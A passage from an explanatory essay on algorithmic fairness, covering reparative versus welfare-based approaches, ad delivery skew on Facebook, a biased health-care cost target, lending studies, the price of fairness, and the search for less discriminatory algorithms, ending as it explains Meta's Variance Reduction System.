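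Their main example is a recruitment tool that Amazon began developing in 2014. The company trained it on ten years of its own employment data, which came mostly from men, and removed information about sex. In 2015 it was still giving women lower scores, for instance if they had attended a women's college. Amazon tried to correct this, but the tool's scores kept relying on new proxies for sex, and the company eventually abandoned it.

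A reparative version would use gender openly. It would raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants, and perhaps lower scores that rested on stereotypical signs of white masculinity. It would also distinguish among women by race, age and disability. This reflects intersectionality, the idea that a Black woman, for example, can face disadvantages that neither racism nor sexism explains alone. If a company could not build such a tool, Davis and colleagues would want it to stop using machine learning to hire.

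In criminal justice, they suggest that a Black defendant should need a higher risk score than a white one before a court treats him as dangerous. They argue that police records exaggerate the risk that poor Black men pose, and that prison does more damage to Black defendants' families and communities. A welfare planner could accept the point about damage, since it concerns the effects of a prison sentence. The two approaches do differ over people who are not badly off now but belong to a group that suffered in the past.

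Reparation has no equivalent of the 0.625 threshold. Davis and colleagues say the technical means already exist, but they give no rule for how large the adjustment should be or when it should end. It is also unclear whether a particular lender owes the debt. Legal claims for reparations normally require a culprit and a victim, but Davis and colleagues argue that this form of disadvantage is too diffuse to trace in that way. In *Redress and worldmaking*, a study of housing, Zhang (2023) notes that philosophers disagree about what "reparations" means. Davis and Williams have since restated the case in a book, *The Injustice of Fairness*.

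### Disability and the power to define people

Fairness measures that compare groups are hard to apply to disability, which does not divide neatly into groups. Bennett and Keyes (2019) point out in *What is the Point of Fairness?* that disabilities take countless forms and that disabled people often choose when to disclose them. A lender could not calculate approval rates for disabled applicants if it did not know which applicants were disabled.

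Bennett and Keyes's deeper criticism concerns systems that would be harmful even if they worked equally well for everyone. Some researchers want to diagnose autism in children from videos of their faces and movements. A fairness audit would show that doctors diagnose autism more readily in white boys, so a model trained on existing diagnoses would miss girls and children of other races. The usual remedy is more varied data, but Bennett and Keyes ask whether children would benefit from an earlier diagnosis, given that the label can lead to harmful therapies. They also ask whether a machine's authority would make it even harder for autistic people to dispute what psychiatrists say about them.

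They raise similar doubts about cameras that describe the world to blind people. Object recognition works worst on household goods common in poorer countries, and better data could correct this. But the same improvements would benefit surveillance, and users may come to trust an expensive commercial device over their own judgement.

Part of Bennett and Keyes's criticism is a welfare argument. They question whether an earlier diagnosis improves children's lives, which is the sort of causal question Kasy wants researchers to ask, but they don't measure the effect. Their complaint about psychiatrists is different, because even if every diagnosis did more good than harm, they would still object that patients had no say in what counted as good. The same objection would apply to a welfare function that somebody else wrote. But many blind people may want the camera, and a critic who opposed it on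 their behalf would also be deciding for them.

### Measuring welfare and choosing weights

A fair criticism is that the figure of 8 in the loan example is much harder to find than the 5. A lender knows what a default costs it, but doesn't usually track how borrowers' lives turn out. The profit rule makes this worse because it never approves 85% applicants, so it produces no evidence about how a loan would affect them.

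The estimate of the borrower's benefit matters because loans can do harm. The average benefit of 8 could combine a gain of 11 for each borrower who repays with a loss of 9 for each who defaults. If the loss from a default were instead 40, because the borrower lost savings or ruined their credit record, the average benefit would fall to 3.35, and the planner would need a weight of about 1.5 to make the loan. If the loss were more than about 62, the loan would hurt the average borrower, and no weight could justify it.

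A lender could get evidence by approving some weaker applicants at random. The expected cost of forty such loans would be about 200. Kasy adds that automated decisions are easier to study than human ones, because a researcher can know every fact the system used. However, his framework assumes that a decision about one person affects no one else. That is reasonable for most loans but not for a promotion, where choosing Lakisha may mean that Greg is not promoted.

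Defenders can also reply that firms already accept rough proxies when they think a goal is worth pursuing. A planner could start with an equally crude measure of welfare, such as a borrower's income two years later, though, as with any proxy, she might improve the measure without improving welfare.

The dispute over weights is harder to settle with data. People disagree about how much more a gain to a poor person should count, and about which gains matter. Björkegren and colleagues found that a government concerned only with schooling should have given priority to richer households in PROGRESA, while one concerned only with consumption should have given priority to indigenous households.

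People who disagree about weights may still make the same decisions. Someone who gives the 85% borrowers a weight of 0.7 and someone who gives them a weight of 3 would both make all 110 loans if money were available. They would disagree only about loans that did less good or cost more. In those cases, stating the weights at least lets others challenge them, which they can't do when a bank's weights are only implied. Stating the weights does not settle who should make the final decision, a question Kasy takes up in a 2025 book on the control of AI.

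### Whether the law allows it

American law now makes it hard to pursue any goal that weights people differently by race or sex. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against Harvard largely ended race-conscious admissions, so a university that treated John as Kasy describes would probably lose in court.

"Special purpose credit programmes" let a lender reserve loans for a group that would otherwise get no credit or worse terms. For-profit lenders used to be able to define that group by a shared trait such as race, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, published a rule that forbids them from selecting people for these programmes by race, colour, national origin or sex. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*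 (2026). The bureau cited the Harvard ruling in support, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026).

In August, seven federal agencies also withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged such programmes (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the CFPB's rule on 29 October. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which represents them, announced the case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

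A welfare planner can weight people by need, so her reply does not depend on the lawsuit. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* notes that the statute behind the rule lets lenders create programmes for an "economically disadvantaged class of persons". Suppose that 60 of the 70 weaker applicants in group B were poor, and 10 of the 40 in group A. With a programme for poor applicants, the lender would make 70 extra loans, 60 of them to group B, without asking anyone's group. Its profit would fall to 100, the same as if it had approved all of B's weaker applicants and none of A's.

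For supporters of reparation, this answer is much weaker because the programme would treat a poor applicant from A exactly like a poor applicant from B. It would also offer nothing to the ten people in B who are not poor but whose families lost out to the same discrimination. Davis and colleagues want institutions to name the groups they have disadvantaged and favour them openly, and they list legal limits on the use of protected traits among the main barriers.

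## Whether the profit goal itself creates group differences

In the loan example, the profit rule passed on a difference in repayment that existed before anyone applied. Critics believe the profit goal also creates new differences, while economists in Becker's tradition expect it to remove some. Researchers have come closest to testing these claims in advertising, health care and lending.

### Advertising and the price of an audience

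When someone opens Facebook, the platform runs an instant auction to choose which advertisement to show. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the score that decides the winner:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for an action, such as a click. The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely a given person is to take that action, and the quality score is a rating of the advertisement's content. Advertisers usually set only a budget, and Meta, Facebook's owner, bids on their behalf.

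Suppose an advertiser bids 20 cents a click for a science careers advertisement, which men and women each have a 1% chance of clicking. With a quality score worth 0.1 cents, the advertisement's total is 0.3 cents for everyone. A clothes shop with the same quality score bids 50 cents a click, and the platform expects 0.3% of men and 0.6% of women to click. The shop's total is 0.25 cents for a man and 0.4 cents for a woman. The platform therefore shows the careers advertisement to men and the shop's advertisement to women, even though the careers advertisement has the same total for both.

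Ad delivery skew is a difference between groups in who sees an advertisement, caused by the platform's choices and not the advertiser's. It can arise when other advertisers bid more to reach one group, but the platform's predictions can also cause it. If the platform expects few women to click on an advertisement for lumberjacks, it will score that advertisement lower for women even when no other advertiser is bidding more for them.

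When an advertiser has a fixed budget, price differences can skew who sees an ad. If reaching a man costs 10 cents and reaching a woman costs 15, then $100 spent as cheaply as possible reaches 1,000 men and no women. Equal delivery reaches 400 of each, a fifth fewer people in total. Real delivery is less extreme because, once the ad has reached the cheapest men, the next ones cost more.

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, report a field test in which a small website about careers in science and engineering advertised on Facebook to all adults in 191 countries, with the same maximum bid for both sexes. Facebook showed the advertisement about 2.5 million times to men and 2.0 million times to women. Among people aged 35 to 44, men got 45% more of these views than women.

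Women who saw the advertisement were more likely than men to click on it, so the platform was not responding to a lack of interest. It also did not seem to have absorbed local prejudice. Lambrecht and Tucker compared countries by women's schooling, employment and legal equality, and none of these explained how many women the advertisement reached. However, the gap between men and women in how many times it appeared was wider where more women worked and narrower where more girls went to secondary school.

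Price was a better explanation. Facebook's recommended bids averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women, with the largest premium for women aged 25 to 44. Records from an online retailer may explain the difference, because they showed that women who clicked on its advertisements were more likely than men to add something to their baskets. Shops therefore had good reason to outbid a careers website to reach women.

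Similar advertisements in the United States produced a gap on three other platforms.

| Platform | Views by men | Views by women | Men's click rate | Women's click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (191 countries) | 2,531,798 | 1,983,915 | 0.13% | 0.17% |
| Google's display network | 38,000 | 26,817 | 0.97% | 1.71% |
| Instagram | 9,595 | 1,560 | 0.59% | 0.27% |
| Twitter | 66,243 | 52,363 | not available | not available |

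This is the reverse of Becker's model, in which prejudice makes a group cheaper to employ. Here, other companies' demand makes women more expensive to reach, and an unprejudiced advertiser saves money by reaching men. More competition for women's attention would widen the gap. Lambrecht and Tucker also tried to run separate campaigns for men and women, which would have let them balance the numbers. Facebook rejected this because its anti-discrimination rules barred job advertisements from excluding either sex.

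In Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, Tucker says the same economics would apply to advertisements for housing, insurance or health care. But the evidence comes from one advertisement, and the researchers saw recommended bids, not the auctions. They also argue that women were at least as easy to find on Facebook as men, but the figures they cite make this less certain. Women made up 59% of Facebook's active users worldwide but held only 44% of its profiles, which was also their share of the advertisement's views.

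Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, ran experiments that avoid this problem. In one, they ran the same advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the people it reached at the lowest budgets and under 45% at the highest. This would be expected if women cost more to reach and an advertiser with a small budget loses most of the auctions for them.

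To study Facebook's predictions, researchers ran different advertisements at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. Rival bids and the number of women online affected each advertisement equally, so any difference in who saw the advertisements had to come from how Facebook treated their content. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) calls this the only known way for an outsider to isolate the effect of the platform's algorithm.

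On Facebook, a bodybuilding advertisement reached an audience that was over 75% male, and a cosmetics advertisement reached one that was over 90% female. The picture made most of the difference. In another test, Ali and colleagues made typically "male" and "female" pictures 98% transparent, so people saw only a white square. When the advertisements were open to all American adults, men still made up about 60% of the audience for the invisible "male" pictures and 45% for the "female" ones. People couldn't have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the images and predicting who would like them.

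They then advertised 11 kinds of job. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs. Facebook does not report race, so the researchers used North Carolina's voter records to build an audience whose Black and white members lived in different areas, then inferred race from where the advertisements appeared. They warn that other advertisements for the same jobs might reach different people.

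Men may be shown more ads for timber jobs because more men are qualified for them. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) accounts for this by comparing ads for jobs with similar requirements but different workforces. For example, 98% of delivery drivers at Domino's were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. The other pairs were software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller. The study ran each comparison three times on each platform. On Facebook, all nine runs reproduced the existing gender imbalance. On LinkedIn, eight runs showed no significant difference, and the ninth showed a small one in the opposite direction.

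LinkedIn also sells advertising for profit, so a commercial goal does not make this kind of skew inevitable. But the LinkedIn result is less certain, because the researchers had to infer sex from location, and LinkedIn withheld the location for 31% to 44% of the views. On Facebook, the gaps narrowed when Imana and colleagues set their ads to reach as many viewers as possible instead of getting as many responses as possible, though seven of nine runs still showed a significant gap.

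Skew can also give a group too much of something. For-profit colleges in the United States have historically aimed their marketing at racial minorities, and some have left their students with poor job prospects. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) paired ads for three for-profit colleges with ads for public ones. Meta showed the for-profit colleges' ads to relatively more Black users, and the difference was significant for two of the three pairs. The difference grew when the researchers used the kind of pictures that the colleges use. An algorithm that learns from past responses can continue the old targeting even if a college now advertises to everyone.

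Advertisers with no interest in profit can get the same result. For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with an American state agency that used Google to advertise help for people starting businesses. The agency wanted to reach as many women as men, but in 2024 Google showed the advertisements disproportionately to users it had labelled male. Corpus and Koenecke say that real differences in response rates can cause such a skew, as can price and stereotyped predictions. If one group responds more often, even perfect predictions will favour it, and equal delivery will bring fewer responses.

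Tests outside the United States have produced similar patterns. The campaign group Global Witness ran job advertisements in six countries, including India and South Africa, and found that Facebook showed mechanics' jobs mostly to men and preschool teaching jobs mostly to women, according to KVIA. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to prevent such discrimination (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). France's rights watchdog found indirect sex discrimination that October, but Meta rejected the ruling (Reuters, 2025, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*). In the United States, Meta now adjusts its bids to reduce skew in advertisements for housing, jobs and credit.

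### Health care and the cost target

American hospitals and insurers use algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complicated illnesses. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues examined a widely used commercial algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), comparing its scores with the medical records and costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for extra help.

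The algorithm did not use race, and its scores came close to predictive parity for cost, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Likely reasons include worse access to care and less trust in doctors. Because the algorithm's target was spending, a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score, so the scores were far from predictive parity for health. At the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8.

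Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the same data, each with a different target. When the target was total cost, 14% of the patients in the top 3% of scores were Black. The share rose to 21% when the target was avoidable cost, such as emergency visits, and to 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The algorithm's developer confirmed the original bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers to test a target that combined cost and health. Black patients had been sicker than white patients with the same score, and the new target reduced that gap by 84%.

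The study shows harm from a cost target, not from profit as such. A public health service with a fixed budget could choose the same target and make the same mistake. Total cost may not even have been the best target for saving money. A programme like this saves money by preventing expensive treatment, so avoidable cost is the more natural choice. Switching to avoidable cost would by itself have raised the Black share of the top group about halfway towards the level that the health target produced.

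A later study, *Overbooked and Overlooked* (2022) by Michele Samorani and colleagues, shows that pursuing efficiency can create a gap between groups even when software predicts the right thing. It examined software that predicts which patients will miss their appointments and puts them in double-booked slots. This saves doctors' time, but if both patients come, one of them has to wait. At the clinic that supplied the data, Black patients missed appointments more often. Software that minimised the combined cost of waiting, idle doctors and overtime would have made them wait about 30% longer than other patients. Predicting something else would not solve this problem, because the clinic needed to predict missed appointments, and the gap came from how the software used those predictions to schedule patients.

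Profit is more directly involved in private Medicare plans. The American government pays an insurer a fixed amount for each older person enrolled, and the insurer keeps much of what it does not spend. In *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a Senate subcommittee reported that the share of requests for nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay that UnitedHealthcare refused rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of its reviews. The figures do not show that automation caused the increase, and they are not broken down by race, so they support the general worry about cost-cutting more than the claim about marginalised groups.

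Other biased targets may have gone unnoticed. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of hospitals. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had tested their accuracy on local patients, but only 44% had tested them for bias.

### Lending

Whether an algorithm helps a group of borrowers depends on what it replaces. Suppose the lender in the original example could not tell strong applicants from weak ones, ignored group membership and charged everyone the same interest rate. An accurate score lets it charge strong applicants less and weak ones more, which helps 60 people in group A and only 30 in group B. If the lender had instead judged applicants by their group's average, and so refused everyone in B, the same score would get 30 of them a loan.

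This helps explain why good studies of lending seem to disagree. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster et al., 2022) compares two kinds of statistical model. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett et al., 2022) compares online lenders with traditional ones, and *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell et al., 2024) compares automated with manual processing. The audit by Coots and colleagues compares groups of borrowers who faced the same algorithm.

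| Study | Loans | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fuster and colleagues | Mortgages issued 2009–2013 | Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from machine learning |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Government-backed mortgages | Online lenders had a similar racial gap in interest rates on one kind of loan and a smaller gap on another |
| Howell and colleagues | Emergency business loans, 2020–2021 | Automation increased lending to Black-owned firms |
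| Coots and colleagues | Online personal loans from 2019 | Black borrowers paid less interest than their risk implied |

Fuster and colleagues trained an older type of model and a machine learning model to predict which borrowers would fall seriously behind on their mortgages. They simulated a competitive market in which lenders set interest rates from each model's predictions. Machine learning was more accurate, but it increased the differences in rates both between racial groups and within them. The researchers attributed most of this change to the new model's more flexible use of ordinary financial details, rather than to its working out people's race from other information. This flexible use resembles the move from one shared rate to individual rates. Because the market was simulated, the study cannot establish what happened when real lenders adopted these models.

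Bartlett and colleagues studied the mortgage rates charged by real lenders, excluding differences due to the risk of default. When a lender sells a mortgage to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, these government-sponsored companies take on that risk for a fee based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The lender therefore has no reason based on credit risk to charge different rates to two borrowers in the same fee category. Yet Black and Latino borrowers paid more, both on these loans and on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. The researchers estimated that this cost them over $450 million a year in total.

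The 2019 working paper "Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era" reported that online lenders discriminated about 40% less than lenders who met borrowers in person, and people still cite that figure. But in the published version, the racial gap in interest rates was about the same for online lenders as for other lenders on mortgages sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller only on federally insured mortgages.

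The gap may arise because lenders charge more where they face little competition, or to people who are unlikely to compare offers. An algorithm that identified such people would increase profit and could widen the gap without any prejudice. However, Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo, in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (2021), found that differences in upfront payments offset the gap in interest rates on federally insured loans. Minority borrowers tended to choose a higher rate in return for paying less upfront, so at least some of the apparent overcharging may reflect how borrowers chose to pay.

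The evidence from Howell and colleagues is the most favourable to Becker's side. During the pandemic, the American government guaranteed loans that helped small firms pay their staff. Private lenders chose which firms to serve, earned a fee for each loan and bore no credit risk. Automated online lenders made about 17% of these loans but more than half of those to Black-owned firms. Black-owned firms relied on them especially heavily in areas with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their own processing, they lent more to Black-owned firms.

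Prejudice was only part of the explanation, since automation also made very small loans worth processing and let banks serve firms further away. In these cases the profit motive aligned with the interests of Black owners. Howell and colleagues found that fraud, existing bank relationships and differences in how firms applied could not fully explain the result. But the software did not have to predict repayment, so the study cannot establish what happens when a lender uses an algorithm to judge risk.

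The platform that Coots and colleagues audited had to judge risk, and did so without using race or sex. If it had priced loans correctly, they should have been about equally profitable in each group. But loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, while loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8%. Loans to women earned 9.1%, and loans to men 8.3%.

The lender aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, but this did not explain the gaps in profit. Black borrowers and men defaulted more often, so that aim would have made loans to them more profitable. Nor were the gaps explained by these groups shopping for loans more skilfully, because they remained in a simulation in which everyone took the first offer. The lender withheld its risk scores, so the researchers trained a similar model on the same information. It underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers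 and overestimated the risk of lending to women.

Adding race and sex to the model corrected these errors. It would also have lowered the approval rate for Black applicants by about 3 percentage points, raised their interest rates by 0.8 points, and increased the approval rate for women by about 1.5 points. American law forbids lenders to use race and sex in this way. The ban therefore protected Black borrowers from a lender using more accurate predictions to seek profit, but it left women paying too much. With the more accurate model, an equity-minded planner would lower the approval threshold for Black applicants, but a profit-seeking lender has no reason to.

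The favourable treatment was relative to risk. Black borrowers still paid higher interest than white borrowers on average (20.2% against 19.4%) and defaulted more often (13.4% against 10.7%). The audit covers one lender and estimates sex from people's names and race from their names and addresses. It also tests only prices, not refusals, so a lender that turned away Black applicants at random and charged the rest fairly would pass.

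### Which causes profit-seeking worsens

Profit-seeking most clearly worsens gaps that come from unequal prices. In Lambrecht and Tucker's test, the advertiser was willing to reach women and women were more likely to respond, but delivery that minimised cost still showed the ad to more men. Neither better data nor less prejudice would have changed this. A charity with a fixed budget would have had the same problem, because it would have bid against shops that expected to earn more from women. Profit also gives lenders a reason to charge more to people who do not shop around.

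An organisation has more commercial reason to look for errors caused by a bad proxy when those errors reduce its own profit. An online lender that overestimates women's risk may lose good customers to a rival, while a hospital that overlooks sick people because they have been cheap to treat may never notice a loss. The health algorithm's developer was willing to try a better target after outsiders found the problem, but the profit motive had not led it to find the problem itself.

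Accurate prediction of unequal circumstances is harder to classify, because a profit goal does not create the difference in repayment or missed appointments but gives a firm a reason to act on it and to keep looking for finer differences. Doing so can hurt a group that benefited from shared prices, as in Fuster and colleagues' simulation, or help a group whose strong applicants were hard to recognise. In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that credit scores are less informative about minority borrowers, largely because their credit files contain less information. They estimated that making the scores equally precise would cut the disparity in mortgage approvals by about half. A lender could profit from the missing information, but it would have to pay to collect it, and rivals might then compete for the borrowers it had found.

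Prejudice among a firm's own staff is the cause of group differences that profit-seeking is most likely to weaken. The best evidence comes from banks that automated their emergency lending. The gain depends on taking the decision away from prejudiced staff, so it does not extend to customers' prejudices, which an algorithm that predicts clicks or sales can still pass on.

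## What fairness costs, and who pays

The lender in the original loan example earns 450 without a fairness constraint and 300 when it has to approve the same share of each group. The price of fairness is the best result without the constraint divided by the best result with it, which here is 450 ÷ 300, or 1.5. A price of 1 means fairness costs nothing. A looser constraint has a lower price. Under the 80 percent rule, the lender can earn 360, so the price is 1.25.

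Two ways of equalising approvals can cost the lender the same amount but affect applicants differently. Approving 60 people in each group costs the lender 150, as does levelling down to 30 in each, but levelling down also takes loans away from strong applicants in group A.

### One round of lending or many

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, measure the price of fairness as the share of profit lost, which would be a third in the loan example. In their model, people with higher credit scores are more likely to repay. Repaying a loan raises the borrower's score, and defaulting lowers it. They measure fairness by the gap between the groups' average scores after the lender has made its decisions, not by approval rates.

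Jabbari and Wang prove that over a single round this kind of limit can cost a lender nearly all its profit, even when the two groups are almost identical. Suppose each group has 100 people, all of them bad risks whose scores would probably fall if they borrowed, except for one good risk in group A. The lender's whole profit comes from lending to him, which raises A's average score. If the gap between the groups' average scores may not grow, the lender has to refuse him unless it also makes bad loans to other people in A so that their scores fall, a tactic that Jabbari and Wang exclude.

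Lending that loses money at first can become profitable over many rounds. The lender in the original example loses 5 on average when it lends to someone with an 85% chance of repaying. If borrowers who repay have a 95% chance of repaying each later loan, and the lender drops anyone who defaults on the first, it can expect to earn about 4.25 per original borrower in the next round (85% of an average profit of 5) and almost as much in the one after. On average, it is therefore ahead after two further rounds.

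Jabbari and Wang study a policy of lending to everyone whose score is likely to rise, even if the lender expects to lose money on them at first. They prove that over enough rounds the gap narrows and the price of fairness falls to almost nothing. In their simulation of a million people over 100 rounds, the policy narrowed the gap and earned more in total than maximising profit in each round.

The proofs depend on strong assumptions. In the version where every loan changes the borrower's score, defaults must be very rare among the people the lender invests in. If scores run from 0 to 100 and group A has a 10-point advantage, the default rate must be well below 10%. The near-zero price also applies only when the limit still allows some gap. The simulation worked without meeting all the conditions, but its borrowers were artificial.

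The model also has only one lender. In a competitive market, a rival could wait until a borrower had repaid his first loan and then offer him a better rate. If he switched, the first lender would have paid 5 to improve the borrower, and the rival would get his later business.

### The frontier between profit and fairness

For each gap in approval rates that the lender allows, there is a highest profit it can earn, and these pairs of gap and profit form a frontier. In the loan example, the highest profit is 300 with no gap and rises by 5 for each percentage point of gap, up to 450 at the 30-point gap that the profit rule produces.

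Wilms and Heitz show that the frontier's position depends on how repayment chances are spread within each group, what each decision is worth to the lender and the applicant, and which fairness measure applies, but not on the lender's software. An auditor could therefore estimate the frontier without building a better model of individual applicants. She would try many combinations of thresholds for the two groups, calculate the profit and the gap each combination produces, and discard every combination that another one beats. Wilms and Heitz compared four million rules this way in an artificial example.

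A lender can narrow the gap without giving up profit unless it is already on the frontier. However, the lending rules on the frontier may treat the groups differently, which the law often forbids, so a lender that follows the law may have to give up more profit than the auditor estimates.

### Equally good models with different gaps

Real lenders are usually off the frontier because their models make mistakes, and two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Suppose the lender can choose among three models. Each departs from the ideal profit rule on 15 applicants, and each of these mistakes costs the lender 5.

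| The model's 15 mistakes | Loans to A | Loans to B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses 15 strong applicants in B | 60 | 15 | 375 |
| Refuses 15 strong applicants in A | 45 | 30 | 375 |
| Approves 15 weak applicants in B | 60 | 45 | 375 |

A lender using the first model could switch to the third without losing any money. Group B would get three times as many loans, and group A would get as many as before.

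The third model is a less discriminatory algorithm, an alternative that serves the same business purpose with smaller differences between groups. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that one almost always exists, because developers can usually build many models that are equally accurate overall. Developers are unlikely to find it unless they look. They already try out different sets of customer details, ways of filling in missing data and training settings to find the most accurate model, so comparing the differences between groups at the same time would add little cost.

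Sometimes changing what a model predicts also narrows the differences between groups. Researchers working with American tax records did this, without collecting new data, by predicting how much money an audit would recover instead of whether a person had cheated.

In an American disparate impact case, the challenger usually has to find a less discriminatory alternative. Black and colleagues would give firms a duty to search for one, since firms have the data and the staff. They also argue that a firm cannot call its model "necessary" if reasonable effort would have uncovered an equally accurate one with a smaller gap between groups.

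The alternative does not always have to be free. When the CFPB took action against Honda's and Toyota's finance companies over the interest that car dealers could add to loans, it named other pricing policies that would have reduced the lenders' income. But the legal pressure to search for alternatives has weakened since Black and colleagues wrote, because federal agencies have withdrawn disparate-impact rules.

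The case of Upstart, an online lender, shows how hard it can be to agree on whether a fairer model performs worse. Upstart voluntarily let an independent monitor examine its model, and the monitor found that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white ones. The monitor then tried every possible subset of the customer details the model used, along with different training settings. It compared the models using Upstart's own measure of performance, which is an estimate with a margin of uncertainty. It treated any model within that margin as equally good, and found several with smaller racial gaps.

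Upstart replied that the monitor's approach "would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models" and declined to adopt it. Both sides had a point, because a model inside the margin may be just as good or slightly worse, and a slight loss of accuracy across many loans can be expensive. The monitor's work took most of two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

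Nikita Kozodoi, Johannes Jacob and Stefan Lessmann compared fairness methods on real credit data in *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2022), and found that lenders could reduce discrimination to a reasonable level while giving up relatively little profit. How much fairness costs depends largely on its aim. In the German credit example by Gupta and colleagues, the price of fairness was about 1.02 when the aim was to do as much as possible for the worse-off group, but above 1.33 when it was to make the groups' welfare exactly equal.

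### The limits of the search

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, are more cautious about what a search can achieve. Their first concern is how a court would recognise a good alternative. Developers normally test a model on data they did not use to build it, but by the time a case reaches court, both sides may have seen all the data.

A challenger could then propose a rule that approves everyone in the lender's old records who repaid, refuses everyone who defaulted, and approves everyone who has applied since. This rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and has no group gap among the new applicants, but no bank could use it. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court cannot decide from the figures alone. It also has to judge whether the alternative would work on future applicants, and should be more suspicious of a complicated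 model than of a simple one.

Laufer and colleagues also examine the argument that a trade-off between accuracy and equality is inevitable. With perfect foresight, the lender in the loan example would earn 1,790. Refusing three of the 91 repayers in group A would equalise the approval rates and reduce its earnings by only 30, to 1,760. They prove that a trade-off is unavoidable only above a point like this one. For any lender that earns 1,760 or less from these applicants, there is some way of choosing borrowers that equalises approval rates and earns at least as much.

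The lender earns only 450, so it cannot claim that the trade-off is mathematically unavoidable. But the proof covers every possible way of choosing borrowers, including ways that require knowing who will repay. With the scores the lender has, equal approval rates still cost 150. To do better, it would need better information, which may be expensive.

A firm might instead object that the search is too hard. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the *least* discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. But a firm can get very close to it, at least if it has full information about the population. A court could handle the remaining difficulty by ignoring tiny improvements.

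To see what a simple search achieves, researchers trained many slightly different versions of the same model, picked the one with the smallest gap between groups in favourable predictions out of up to 100, and tested it on new data. On American census data about who earned more than $50,000, the gap always narrowed. It shrank by 4.5 percentage points for one type of model, with no significant change in performance, and by only about 1 point for another, whose performance improved slightly. On the smaller German credit data set, where the gap was already tiny, the search made no significant difference.

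The chosen model was often not the best of those tried. With the German data, it had the smallest gap on new applicants less than 2% of the time, about as often as a model picked at random from 100 would. Black and colleagues suggest that a court might fault a firm for rejecting a model with a smaller gap. These results are a reason for caution about that suggestion, because a firm that searches honestly will sometimes reject a model that later turns out to have been fairer.

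Lenders also lack repayment records for the applicants they refused, so nobody can directly check how accurate an alternative would be for those applicants. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, offer a partial solution when accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means demographic parity. Their method can sometimes identify an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, regardless of whether the refused applicants would have repaid. For other measures, they have to assume that refused and accepted applicants with the same recorded details would have repaid equally often. This assumption would fail if a loan officer noticed something that was never recorded.

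### Meta's settlement

Meta's advertising system is an unusually well-documented case of a large company accepting a numerical fairness constraint. In 2022 Meta settled a US Justice Department case alleging discrimination in its housing advertisements. It agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, which narrows differences by sex and race in who sees these advertisements. Meta later voluntarily extended the system to advertisements for jobs and credit.

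"Variance" has a special meaning here. The system starts with the eligible audience, the people who fit the advertiser's criteria and have seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. It works out what share of all those views went to each group, then compares this with the group's share of views of the advertisement in question:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share of eligible views − share of this advertisement's views|.

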